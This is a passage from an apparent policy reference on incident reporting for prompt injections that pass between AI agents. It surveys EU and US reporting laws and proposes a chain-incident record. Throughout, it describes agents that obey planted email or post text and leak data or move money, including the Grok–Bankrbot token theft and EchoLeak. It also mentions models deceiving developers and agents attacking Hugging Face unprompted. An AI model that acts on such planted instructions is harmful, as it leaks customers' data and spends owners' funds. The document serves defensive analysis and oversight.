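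| DORA (EU finance) | Financial firms | A major computer-related incident | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU products) | The product's manufacturer | An exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | 24 hours | Possibly, for an agent's vendor |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | The provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious harm | 15 days, or less in the gravest cases | No |
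| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the most powerful models | Death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of such models | Similar to SB 53 | 72 hours, from January 2027 | No |
| CIRCIA (US infrastructure) | Critical infrastructure firms | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, once the rule takes effect | No |

### A data breach like any other

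The leak alone triggers the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The retailer is the "controller" because it decides what the customer data are for, and the delivery company is the "processor" because it handles the data on the retailer's behalf. A processor that learns of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. Fraudsters could easily use a list of people expecting a sofa, so the retailer would probably have to report.

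The notification must describe the data, the approximate number of people affected, the likely consequences and the firm's response, but the regulation doesn't require it to mention AI. The retailer could truthfully write that an outsider had obtained a customer list through its delivery partner. The authority would then have an accurate report, delivered on time, that couldn't be used to count prompt injections.

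These terms may loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches. The proposal was part of a data and cybersecurity package, which came out alongside a separate set of changes to the AI Act, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Two other EU laws apply only to certain sectors. NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity, covers courier services but not furniture shops, so only the delivery company might have to report under it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) summarises the timetable: an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. An incident counts if it caused severe disruption or could cause it. A leaked list doesn't stop deliveries, but the directive also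 counts considerable damage to other people. The final report has to give the likely root cause, so it could mention an injection if the company had discovered it.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) would apply if the second agent belonged to a bank. Its standard template has a field for whether the incident originated with an outside provider or another financial firm. This comes close to recording a chain, but the field identifies a company rather than an agent.

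### The AI Act's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act wouldn't require a report on the leaked list, because handling emails about sofas isn't a "high-risk" use of AI. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. Under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or is a breach of the law that harms people across several countries.

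*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed the rules that define such systems, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. It left the start date of Article 73 at 2 August 2026. The most natural reading is that the reporting duty already exists but hardly any system can trigger it yet. Most systems already in use when the postponed rules start to apply will remain exempt unless their designs change significantly.

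Suppose the same attack happens in 2029, and the second agent screens job applicants for an employer, so the leaked files are CVs. Under the European Commission's draft, the employer would have 24 hours to tell the agent's provider. The provider would have to investigate, but it couldn't alter the system in a way that might obscure the cause until it had informed the authorities. The draft gives modifying log files as an example. A provider that deleted planted text from an agent's memory before informing the authorities might therefore break the rule.

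Even then, the leak might not count as serious. A breach of fundamental rights qualifies, but the draft limits this to significant interference "on a large scale", and its examples all involve bias or misidentification. For harm to property, the draft says damage should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price, which makes sense for a broken machine but not for stolen money.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance and its reporting template assume a single system and a single event. They want the guidance to state that harm can arise from interactions between AI systems. Their point about the template is fair, but the draft's test of causation is more flexible than they suggest. A malfunction counts as a cause, even an indirect one, if the harm would not have happened without it. In the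 CV case, the leak would not have happened without both agents, so if both were high-risk systems, both providers could owe a report. The harder problem is that the providers may not know about each other's agents.

Reports on one chain could also go to different authorities. If the same company makes an agent and the model it runs on, its reports generally go to the Commission's AI Office under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Other providers report to national authorities, which must then notify the Commission. Someone there would still have to notice that the two reports described one event. The law gives them little help, because the AI Act has no legal definition of "agent", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out. The 2026 regulation does mention "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes for the bodies that test AI systems.

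### When the product is at fault

The Cyber Resilience Act can require a report even if nobody has suffered harm. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in software and connected devices sold in the EU. They report through a website that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs and describes in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. Before then, companies disclosed vulnerabilities mainly by choice, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

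For the leaked list, the duty to report would fall on the vendor of one of the agents. ComplexDiscovery notes that a vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence of exploitation. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility", which could cover an agent's tendency to obey planted text. But the vendor has to learn of the attack first, and the Act doesn't require the retailer to tell the vendor. The vendor might also say that the agents behaved as intended, as ServiceNow did when AppOmni reported its attack. The Act generally doesn't cover an agent that customers use only as an online service.

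The explanatory page *Severe incident having an impact on the security of a product* quotes a recital that ties the term "severe incident" to the systems a manufacturer uses to develop, produce or maintain its product. Unlike a customer's leaked list, the unauthorised release of Cline fits that description, and a manufacturer would probably have to report a similar release today.

The first field of the reporting form asks whether the report concerns a vulnerability or an incident, not whether AI was involved, according to a glossary published by ENISA (2026). An injection passed between agents could involve both, or neither if each product worked as its maker intended.

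### Laws for model developers

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful "frontier" models, took effect in January 2026. It requires their developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of incident:

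- access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The leaked customer list falls far below this threshold. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 exceeded the $1 billion threshold, but the published accounts do not show a frontier model acting in any of the listed ways. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face without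 an attacker directing them, but there were no reported injuries or billion-dollar losses. A duty to report would therefore probably depend on the clause about deception.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar thresholds but a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The retailer would not have to report under either law, because it only uses a model. California's report is a short description that includes the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it has no specific item on delegation.

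The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code helps them comply. Gardhouse observes in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the code recognises risks that arise only from interactions between agents, but doesn't explain how to reduce them or whether the model's developer is responsible.

### The United States

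An American retailer could lose the same list without having to report it to anyone. State breach laws mostly protect names combined with something more sensitive, such as a Social Security or bank account number. A publicly traded company must disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, but few retailers would consider the loss of 6,000 addresses material.

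Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). In 2022, Congress passed a law, CIRCIA, to extend this duty to critical infrastructure. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending in November. Once the rule takes effect, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Separate rules that would give government contractors with sensitive data 72 hours to report were close to completion in October, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

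CISA introduced a new form in November 2026 on which firms indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. The form describes the attacker's behaviour in terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a framework for cyberattacks in general. MITRE has a separate framework, ATLAS, for attacks on AI. Two firms hit by the same planted email could reasonably classify it differently, one as social engineering because it contained a deceptive request, and the other as hacking because it exploited software.

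### How the same attack drops out of sight

Small changes to the Belgian case are enough to remove the duty to report or hide the cause.

Suppose the attacker asks for a refund of €4,000 instead of the customer list. The attack leaks no personal data and stops no service, and neither firm is in finance, so neither has to report it under the laws in the table.

If the delivery company's agent refuses to send the list, the case is a near miss. The GDPR doesn't apply because nobody received any data. NIS2 defines near misses but makes reporting them voluntary. The AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents, and a serious hazard that hurts nobody doesn't count as one. The Cyber Resilience Act might still apply because the attacker exploited the first agent, but that agent's vendor would have to find out about it. If the attacker turned out to be a researcher, the vendor would probably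 not have to report it, because findings from good-faith tests are exempt, according to Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Reporting Obligations*.

A firm can also report on time and give the wrong cause. The delivery company sees that someone requested the list with the retailer's access token, assumes a thief stole the token, and cancels it. The retailer reports a breach caused by "compromised credentials". Both firms have met their deadlines, and neither has a legal reason to look further once the token is cancelled. The planted email may still be in the retailer's inbox, where its agent can read it again.

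An incident is hardest to track when each firm sees only its own half of it. The retailer's log shows that its agent asked a regular partner for a customer list. The delivery company's log shows a valid request from a client and a file sent to the address the client gave. As far as the delivery company can tell, it has followed the retailer's instructions as a processor should, so it sees no breach to report. The retailer, as controller, has 72 hours to report a breach, but the clock doesn't start until it becomes aware of one. Customers may not start to receive suspicious calls for months, and by then one of the firms may have deleted its logs.

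Making one party responsible for the whole chain would be difficult. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, points out that the factors behind such risks are spread across model developers, system designers and the firms that configure agents. A more practical rule would require any firm that finds planted text in its agent's inputs to warn the firms whose agents received that agent's output. Business partners could put such a rule in their contracts without any change in the law.

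### Where a firm can report by choice

Several organisations accept voluntary reports. MITRE has run an AI incident-sharing scheme since 2024. Firms submit accounts of attacks, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing them with other participants. The retailer could use the scheme, though the staff time spent on it would mainly benefit others. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from the public, but only about critical safety incidents.

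CISA encourages voluntary reports from any organisation, and a federal programme for infrastructure information can protect them from disclosure. CISA also has a newer form for nominating vulnerabilities to its public list of exploited ones. A nomination needs a CVE number, confirmed exploitation and guidance on how to fix the problem, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s new KEV nomination form opens reporting to vendors and researchers*. An injection between agents could easily have neither a CVE number nor such guidance. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also provides for voluntary reports, but ENISA's platform did not accept them when it opened, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide.

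People who report an incident voluntarily most often tell the vendor. This can work well, as when Google hardened its repository after Lisichkin's first report, but Cline gave Khan no proper answer for more than a month. Vendors can usually decide whether to publish what they learn, and a customer who reports an attack may never hear whether others had the same problem. Government guidance on agents, such as the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, can recommend good practice but doesn't oblige a private firm to report.

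Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the AI Act's draft guidance for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents. People can complain to the authorities about a breach of the Act, but that means accusing a company of breaking the law. Someone who has only noticed two agents behaving strangely may not want to do that.

### Why firms stay silent

Liability is probably the strongest reason for a firm to say little about how an incident happened. A retailer that writes "our agent obeyed a stranger's email" gives its customers' lawyers evidence to use against it. It may also be admitting to the delivery company that it broke their contract, and to its insurer that it gave an agent more access than the policy allowed. Lawyers will therefore often advise a firm to describe the loss but say as little as possible about its cause.

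Vendors risk more harm to their reputation, because one customer's incident may worry all the others. A vendor that publishes its incidents can also look less safe than a competitor that publishes none. Catalogues make this worse when readers treat the number of entries under a company's name as a measure of danger.

Fear of copycats is more reasonable for injections than for most attacks. Exploiting a software flaw may require writing new code, but anyone can paste the text of a working injection into an email. Vendors can't always respond with a patch, because models still have no reliable way to separate instructions from data. A firm that publishes the exact wording might expose hundreds of others that use the same agents. That is a good reason to withhold the wording, but the firm could still disclose that an injection took place and passed between two agents.

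Firms also withhold the most useful evidence. Ezell and colleagues note that voluntary databases usually lack an agent's recorded reasoning, which could show why an injection worked. That reasoning may contain customers' data or reveal how the vendor built its product.

### What aviation does differently

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The crash led the US aviation regulator, the FAA, to set up a national confidential reporting system.

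The system deals with fear of punishment in two ways. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. NASA may call the reporter with questions, then removes identifying details before adding the account to a public database. The FAA also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, had no recent record of violations, and was not involved in a crime or an accident. NASA returns a dated slip that the reporter can use as proof.

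This addresses the problems of liability and reputation fairly well, and the retailer's case shows how it might work for prompt injection. An engineer at the delivery company could report a strange request to an independent body, which would remove both firms' names and warn others. If the retailer's engineer also reported, the body's staff might recognise that the two reports described parts of the same incident. Regulators could agree not to fine a firm for a mistake it reported promptly, while leaving customers free to claim compensation.

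Copycats are a bigger obstacle, because attackers could reuse a published injection, whereas nobody reads aviation bulletins to copy a pilot's mistake. A reporting scheme for injections would have to publish the general method and give the attack text only to vetted people. Pilots also tend to know when they have come close to a mountain, but a firm may not know that its agent nearly sent out a customer list, and even with confidentiality it can't report an event it didn't notice.

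Such a system also wouldn't show how often incidents occur. NASA's system has received more than two million reports, and NASA warns users that they can't tell from these how often an event occurs. Pilots choose whether to report, and their reasons change. Suppose there are 1,000 altitude errors one year and pilots report 10 per cent of them. The next year there are 800, but after a publicity campaign pilots report 20 per cent. Reports rise from 100 to 160 while errors fall by a fifth. The promise of leniency also distorts the figures, because a pilot who knows that a controller saw the error has more to gain from reporting than one whose error nobody saw.

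Aviation has this problem even though it knows roughly how many flights take place. For agents, the number of hops is also unknown. Aviation instead gets its accident rates from mandatory reports of crashes, which are very hard to hide. Many airlines also analyse data from every flight, which reveals errors that pilots did not report. The equivalent for agents would be a random audit of delegated tasks, with or without a confidential reporting scheme.

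### The case against broader duties

A general duty to report injections would be expensive, and many of the reports would be worthless. For a sense of scale, the proposed CIRCIA rule would cover 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Companies that commented on the rule feared that its definition of an incident would flood CISA with low-impact reports, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. They also objected to handing over sensitive information. Another complaint is that reporting duties overlap. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a utility may already have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

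The objection is strongest against a duty to report attempts. Suppose 10,000 firms each reported five suspicious emails a day. At ten minutes per report, officials would need about 1,000 full-time staff to read them. Most reports would describe harmless text or false alarms, and the few that mattered would be easy to miss. The European Commission gives similar reasons in its draft for why the AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents.

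Reports can also be dangerous. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer may have to report an exploited flaw within 24 hours, often before it has a fix, and a database of such flaws would be valuable to criminals and spies. According to the European Commission, national security teams normally pass reports on to their counterparts in other countries, but may delay doing so on justified security grounds. A manufacturer can also ask for special handling of vulnerabilities, but not of severe incidents. These delays suit flaws that a vendor can fix in a few weeks. It isn't clear when the delay should end for an injection that has no complete fix.

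These are good arguments against making every firm report every planted email, but they are weaker against asking better questions of firms that already have to report. The retailer must fill in a breach notification anyway, and it would take only a minute or two more to answer whether an AI agent took the harmful action and whether another agent had prompted it. The form would have to accept "don't know", which might well be the most common answer at first.

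## What an incident record needs to contain

Two extra questions on a breach form could reveal that one agent had prompted another. An investigator also needs to know where the planted text entered, what each agent passed on, and why the last agent was able to do harm. The most detailed guidance on this is Ezell and colleagues' framework for analysing agent incidents. The OECD and MITRE formats cover AI incidents more broadly. None of the three has a field for the order in which agents handled the text.

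### Ezell and colleagues' framework

Ezell and colleagues base their approach on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a crash back through a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the code that connects the model to its tools (scaffolding) | Scaffolding lets hostile emails through to the model |
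| Contextual factors | The agent's task, tools and information | An email contains a hidden instruction |
| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent treats the hidden line as a request from its user |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" only as a label for a visible mistake and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person. One incident can have causes in all three groups, and each cause needs a different fix.

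Their worked example is EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. One system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding neither caught the malicious email nor stopped confidential data from leaving. The contextual factor was that an attacker could send a message to the inbox. The cognitive error is uncertain. The model may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Microsoft would need to know which error occurred to judge whether its fix was adequate, but the public advisories leave out the logs and recorded reasoning that could show this.

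Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a report should include from what developers and the firms that deploy agents should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Subject | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times and anonymised user and session numbers |
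| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and settings such as temperature (which controls randomness) | Training and design documents, and a log of changes to each version |
| Tools | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do and reach, how to use it, whether it needs a login, and what it collects about the user | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, the tool's state before and after, and any errors |

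Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a set period, and longer if an investigation begins or if the agent does risky work such as making financial decisions. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default, which could make a full investigation impossible. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues also want developers to give investigators secure access to the model and its scaffolding so they can rerun the event.

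They acknowledge that their list of causes is incomplete and that an agent's recorded reasoning doesn't always match what produced its actions. They also note that organisations have no secure system for sharing such sensitive records, and that without new laws, firms would keep the records only by choice.

The framework's main problem for a chain of agents is that it analyses one agent at a time. Ezell and colleagues note that a system may contain several models and that all their logs can help, but they don't explain how to join them. At the wholesaler, the misleading summary is both the result of the mail agent's error and a contextual factor for the next agent. An investigator could apply the framework to each agent separately, but would need a record of every hop to connect the results.

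### The OECD and MITRE formats

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's format in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls, and reduced them to 29. Ten appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 filled gaps. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

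Criterion 24, the only one about chains, is an optional checkbox for incidents linked to the "interaction of multiple AI systems", with room for a short explanation. The systems' names and versions are also optional, so the wholesaler could fill in every mandatory field without mentioning a second agent. An unchecked box could mean that there was no second agent, that the owner didn't know of one, or that the owner skipped the question.

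*AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, turns the criteria into a machine-readable record. The field for multiple systems is still optional, and its name has an extra letter in the machine-readable version, so programs built from different parts of the standard could look for it under different names. The standard also lists a companion "Security Container", which would be a natural place for details of a chain.

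The OECD blog post *safety and security are not the same*, which doesn't represent the organisation's official view, argues that the OECD's format lacks information that security specialists need, such as a classification of the vulnerability. It proposes extra fields that would apply only to security incidents. Chain fields could likewise appear only when someone ticks criterion 24. *Position* (2024), a paper that draws on expert interviews, also argues that neither ordinary security formats nor general AI safety formats are enough for attacks on AI.

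*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists four subjects on which sharing information is useful: the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how someone detected the incident. The format for MITRE's voluntary sharing scheme is based on STIX 2.1, a common language for sharing information about cyberattacks, so security teams can use it with tools they already have. STIX can link objects, so it could represent a chain, but MITRE's public descriptions don't mention one.

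| What a chain record needs | Ezell and colleagues | OECD format | MITRE's public descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the planted text entered | Somewhere in the logs | Free text only | No separate field mentioned |
| Agents in order | Absent | Absent, apart from the checkbox | Not mentioned |
| What passed at each hop | Each component's inputs and outputs, with no links between agents | Absent | Not mentioned |
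| Each agent's authority and its source | Access to tools, but not authority from another agent | Overall level of autonomy only | Not mentioned |
| What each safeguard did | Somewhere in the logs | Absent | Not mentioned |
| An explicit "unknown" | Absent | Absent | Not mentioned |

The Agent Incident Registry fills some of these gaps. It has fields for the entry route and safeguards, and it marks missing values explicitly, but it doesn't record the order of agents either.

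### A record for a chain

The record below is original to this reference. It combines parts of these formats with new fields for the chain, and no organisation has adopted or tested it. The right-hand column uses the version of the wholesaler example with an orchestrator between the mail agent and the payments agent.

| Field | Question it answers | Answer at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Entry | Where did the planted text come in, and who controlled that place? | An email, written by a stranger |
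| 2. Agents | Which agents handled it, in what order, who ran each, and on which model and version? | Mail agent, orchestrator, payments agent, all run by the wholesaler |
| 3. Hops | What did each agent pass to the next? | A summary with a payment request, then a task to pay £4,000 |
| 4. Authority | What could each agent do, and who or what gave it that power? | The payments agent could spend from the firm's account, with a credential from the owner |
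| 5. Action | What did the last agent do, and when? | Paid £4,000 to account 4471 |
| 6. Safeguards | Which protections existed, and what did each do? | The email filter was on and missed the hidden line |
| 7. Harm and recovery | Who lost what, and how much came back? | The wholesaler lost £4,000; the bank refunded nothing |
| 8. Discovery | Who noticed, how, and how long afterwards? | The owner, from a bank statement, 19 days later |
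| 9. Evidence | What supports each answer? | The agents' logs, the email and the bank's confirmation |
| 10. Identifiers | Which known flaws and attack techniques does it match? | Prompt injection; no CVE number |
| 11. Counting labels | Which event, campaign and victim is this? | One event, one victim, campaign unknown |

Fields 1 to 3 and 5 show whether the case passes the tests for planting, following and a second action, and field 7 shows whether there was harm. The record should list every agent and hop, with no fixed limit of two agents. If one agent passes the text to three others, each transfer needs its own line. The record should also include whether the sender was delegating a task or writing to a peer.

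Ezell and colleagues give four examples of how an agent may get access to a tool: it needs no permission, uses the user's credentials, uses the developer's credentials, or creates its own account. In a chain of agents, the agent may also have received its authority from another agent, or an outsider may have increased that authority, as the attacker reportedly did by sending Grok's wallet a membership NFT.

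An incident record should show whether each safeguard was absent, switched off, on but ineffective, overridden by a person, or successful. A yes-or-no answer is too crude because different failures need different fixes. In Unit 42's attack on the energy-advice app, the guardrail that would have stopped it was switched off, which a firm would fix by changing a setting. ServiceNow's protection was on throughout AppOmni's attack and failed, which calls for a better defence.

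Recording the delay before discovery helps with counting incidents as well as investigating them. If half of all recorded incidents took more than a month to discover, a low count for last month is probably incomplete.

An incident record needs an evidence rating for each answer as well as for the whole record, because one case can rest on very different kinds of proof. In the Grok theft, the blockchain proves the transfer, but the attacker's message survives only in other people's descriptions. Kumar and colleagues rate whole records, with 457 in their registry rated high-confidence and 30 medium-confidence. A simple scale for individual answers would separate original logs, statements by someone with direct knowledge, second-hand accounts, and inference.

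Identifiers connect an incident to what defenders already know. If a chain has no CVE number, a Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) number can identify the general kind of weakness. Liaghati and Baker (2024) mention CWE-1426, which covers software that fails to properly validate the output of generative AI. That is close to what went wrong when Bankrbot acted on Grok's reply. They also list "LLM Prompt Self-Replication" as an addition to MITRE ATLAS, but that label fits an instruction that copies itself, not one that an agent merely passes on.

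Technique names are more useful when a record lists them in the order the attacker used them. In the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026), researchers matched attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques and drew the steps as a flow, which let them identify techniques that attackers depend on. An incident record could show the same kind of sequence by naming the technique used at each hop between agents.

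Any field may also need to allow the answers "unknown", "not applicable", "withheld" and "none found after checking". Suppose 100 records have a checkbox for a working safeguard, and 20 are ticked. If the other 80 consist of 30 clear noes and 50 unknowns, the true share of systems with a safeguard could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, but a reader who sees only the ticks would put it at 20 per cent.

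Adding a field to an incident record doesn't guarantee useful data. Kumar and colleagues have fields for the privileges of an agent's tools and the size of financial losses, but left both out of their main analysis because too few sources gave that information. Most of their sources are public accounts. A firm with its own logs could often supply the information in minutes.

### The Grok theft as a record

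Public sources are enough to fill in most fields for the theft through Grok and Bankrbot at least partly.

| Field | What public sources support | What stays empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Entry | A public post on X by the attacker | The exact text, because the post is gone |
| 2. Agents | Grok, run by xAI, then Bankrbot, run by Bankr | Both models and versions; whether Bankrbot runs in a loop |
| 3. Hops | One: a public reply with the decoded instruction and Bankrbot's tag | Whether the attacker asked Grok to relay the message or only to translate it |
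| 4. Authority | Grok's X account controlled the wallet; Bankrbot could move its tokens; an NFT expanded what the wallet could transfer | Who put the NFT there, according to a reliable source |
| 5. Action | Transfer of 3 billion DRB on the Base network, 4 May 2026 | Nothing essential |
| 6. Safeguards | Bankr's earlier block on Grok's replies was absent after a rewrite | Whether Grok or Bankrbot had another filter, and what it did |
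| 7. Harm and recovery | Tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000; 80 per cent returned, according to Bankr's developer | The final amount recovered; who bore the rest |
| 8. Discovery | Bankrbot announced the transfer in public | Who first recognised it as a theft, and when |
| 9. Evidence | Strong for the transfer, fair for the lost block, weak for the attacker's post | Both companies' internal logs |
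| 10. Identifiers | AI Incident Database number 1556; prompt injection | A CVE number, if one exists |
| 11. Counting labels | One event | Whether it belongs to a wider campaign |

The AI Incident Database describes the linked funds as "returned or converted", which doesn't establish how much the owner got back. The recovery field therefore needs the developer's figure with its source, rather than a confirmed total.

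Some of the details missing from the table were also missing when ROGUE-AI tried to reproduce the theft. xAI and Bankr could probably supply the versions and safeguard settings easily, if they kept them. The attacker's post is harder to recover, but Grok must have received its text to translate it, so xAI's logs may still contain a copy.

### A short report first

A form with 11 fields, some of them repeated for every agent, would discourage many people from reporting. MITRE kept the number of required fields low to make sharing easier, as IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) reported. But a short form doesn't record how the injection passed from agent to agent. A firm under pressure to restore its service may also not yet know which agent made the mistake.

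It makes more sense to ask for a short report within a few days and a full one after the investigation. The AI Act already allows this for serious incidents. Article 73, reprinted in ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026), lets a provider send an incomplete report and complete it later. The first report could have seven questions:

1. What harm occurred, and when?
2. Did an AI agent take the harmful action?
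3. Did another agent's output prompt it?
4. Had any of the agents read text from outside the organisation?
5. Which products, models and versions took part?
6. Could it still be happening?
7. Has someone saved the logs and the outside text?

The last question matters most in the first few days, because data may be deleted after 30 days, before the investigation ends. Model versions are also easy to lose, since a vendor can replace a model without the customer noticing. Most other answers can wait, and "unknown" should be acceptable for all of them. Later answers should be added beside the first ones, with dates, so that readers can see whether a firm changed its account, as Binance did.

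Whoever runs the scheme should test the questions on known cases before adopting them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need a stronger response. They used ten real and constructed cases, some involving several agents, and found that the criteria depended on other groundwork, including definitions. In a similar trial here, two people would independently fill in the record for Grok, Cline, Binance and the Hugging Face attack. If they disagreed about whether Bankrbot was a second agent, the instructions would need revising before anyone counted the results.

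### Near misses

A near miss should get a full record when an agent followed the planted text but something later in the chain prevented harm. The harm field would be "none", and the safeguards field would explain what stopped the attack. That information can't come from thefts, which only show defences that failed.

Attempts that every agent ignored are too numerous to record individually. A monthly total is enough, with a few examples if the wording is new. Some cases fall in between, such as when the payments agent prepares a transfer but cancels it before sending. These should count as near misses, because a small change in the agent's response might have led to a loss.

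The OECD's severity field, like its definition of a hazard, doesn't separate near misses from attempts or demonstrations. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats how far a risk has materialised as a separate design choice from the type of incident. The chain record can make the same separation by using the four tests.

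Reporting near misses should stay voluntary at first. Firms with good monitoring will report more of them, so a legal duty to report could make the most careful firms look the most dangerous.

### When each firm has half of the chain

A single record suits the wholesaler, which runs all its agents. In the Belgian case, the retailer has the planted email and the delivery company has the log of the disclosure. If they shared one file, they would have to agree on what happened before either could report. It could also expose each firm's private data to the other.

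Each firm should file its own record, and both records should carry the same event number. The firms may not know about each other's reports, but both have the message that the retailer's agent sent to the delivery company's agent. If each submits a hash of that message, a central body can match the two records without seeing the text. The firms have to hash exactly the same version, since one extra space would change the result. Hashes of short or predictable messages need a secret key here too. A message identifier that both systems store would be more reliable than a hash.

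Two linked records still count as one event, but they may disagree about its cause. The delivery company might report stolen credentials, while the retailer's logs show signs of injection. The central body should keep both explanations, with the evidence for each, and record its own verdict separately. The AI Incident Database already has a modest version of this. According to its *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, organisations involved in an incident can add their own account to its entry.

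ETSI's *Global Framework* describes a shared directory of repositories, with each one's address, contact and access rules. This can help people find separate repositories, but someone would still have to match reports of the same event.

A flaw should also have its own record, linked to every event that exploited it. Kumar and colleagues separate a disclosed flaw from a later attack only when the attack has a distinct source and raises a separate question about whether harm occurred. This prevents duplicates in a catalogue of public reports, but a later theft can be hard to see if it shares a record number with the flaw. In the Cline case, separate records would have shown clearly that the researcher's disclosure came before the unauthorised release.

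### Who can see which fields

Other firms need enough detail to protect themselves, but the same detail can help the next attacker. Three levels of access would resolve this conflict for most fields in the record.

| Public | Restricted to vetted defenders | Investigators only |
|---|---|---|
| Products, versions and the order of agents | Exact wording of the planted text | Complete logs and recorded reasoning |
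| Type of entry channel | Unfixed weaknesses | Personal data and private messages |
| Action, harm and recovery | Addresses and accounts the attacker used | Identity of a victim who wants to stay anonymous |
| What each safeguard did | Detailed steps to reproduce the attack | Contracts and internal security settings |
| Evidence ratings and unknowns | | |

As in the logs, working credentials should appear at none of these levels.

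MITRE's scheme already makes a similar division. Anyone can submit an incident, but MITRE shares the data with trusted contributors. Liaghati and Baker describe a data-sharing agreement with those who submit incidents, a protected database and possible dashboards of overall trends. ETSI's directory also has an access field, but it applies to a whole resource, such as a members-only repository. A chain record needs an access setting for each field, because otherwise one sensitive email would keep the entire case private.

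Removing names may not make a record anonymous. A description of a social network's chatbot whose cryptocurrency wallet lost 3 billion tokens would still identify Grok. For an ordinary victim such as the wholesaler, giving only an approximate amount and month would usually be enough protection. Product names should normally stay public even when the vendor objects, because its other customers may face the same attack.

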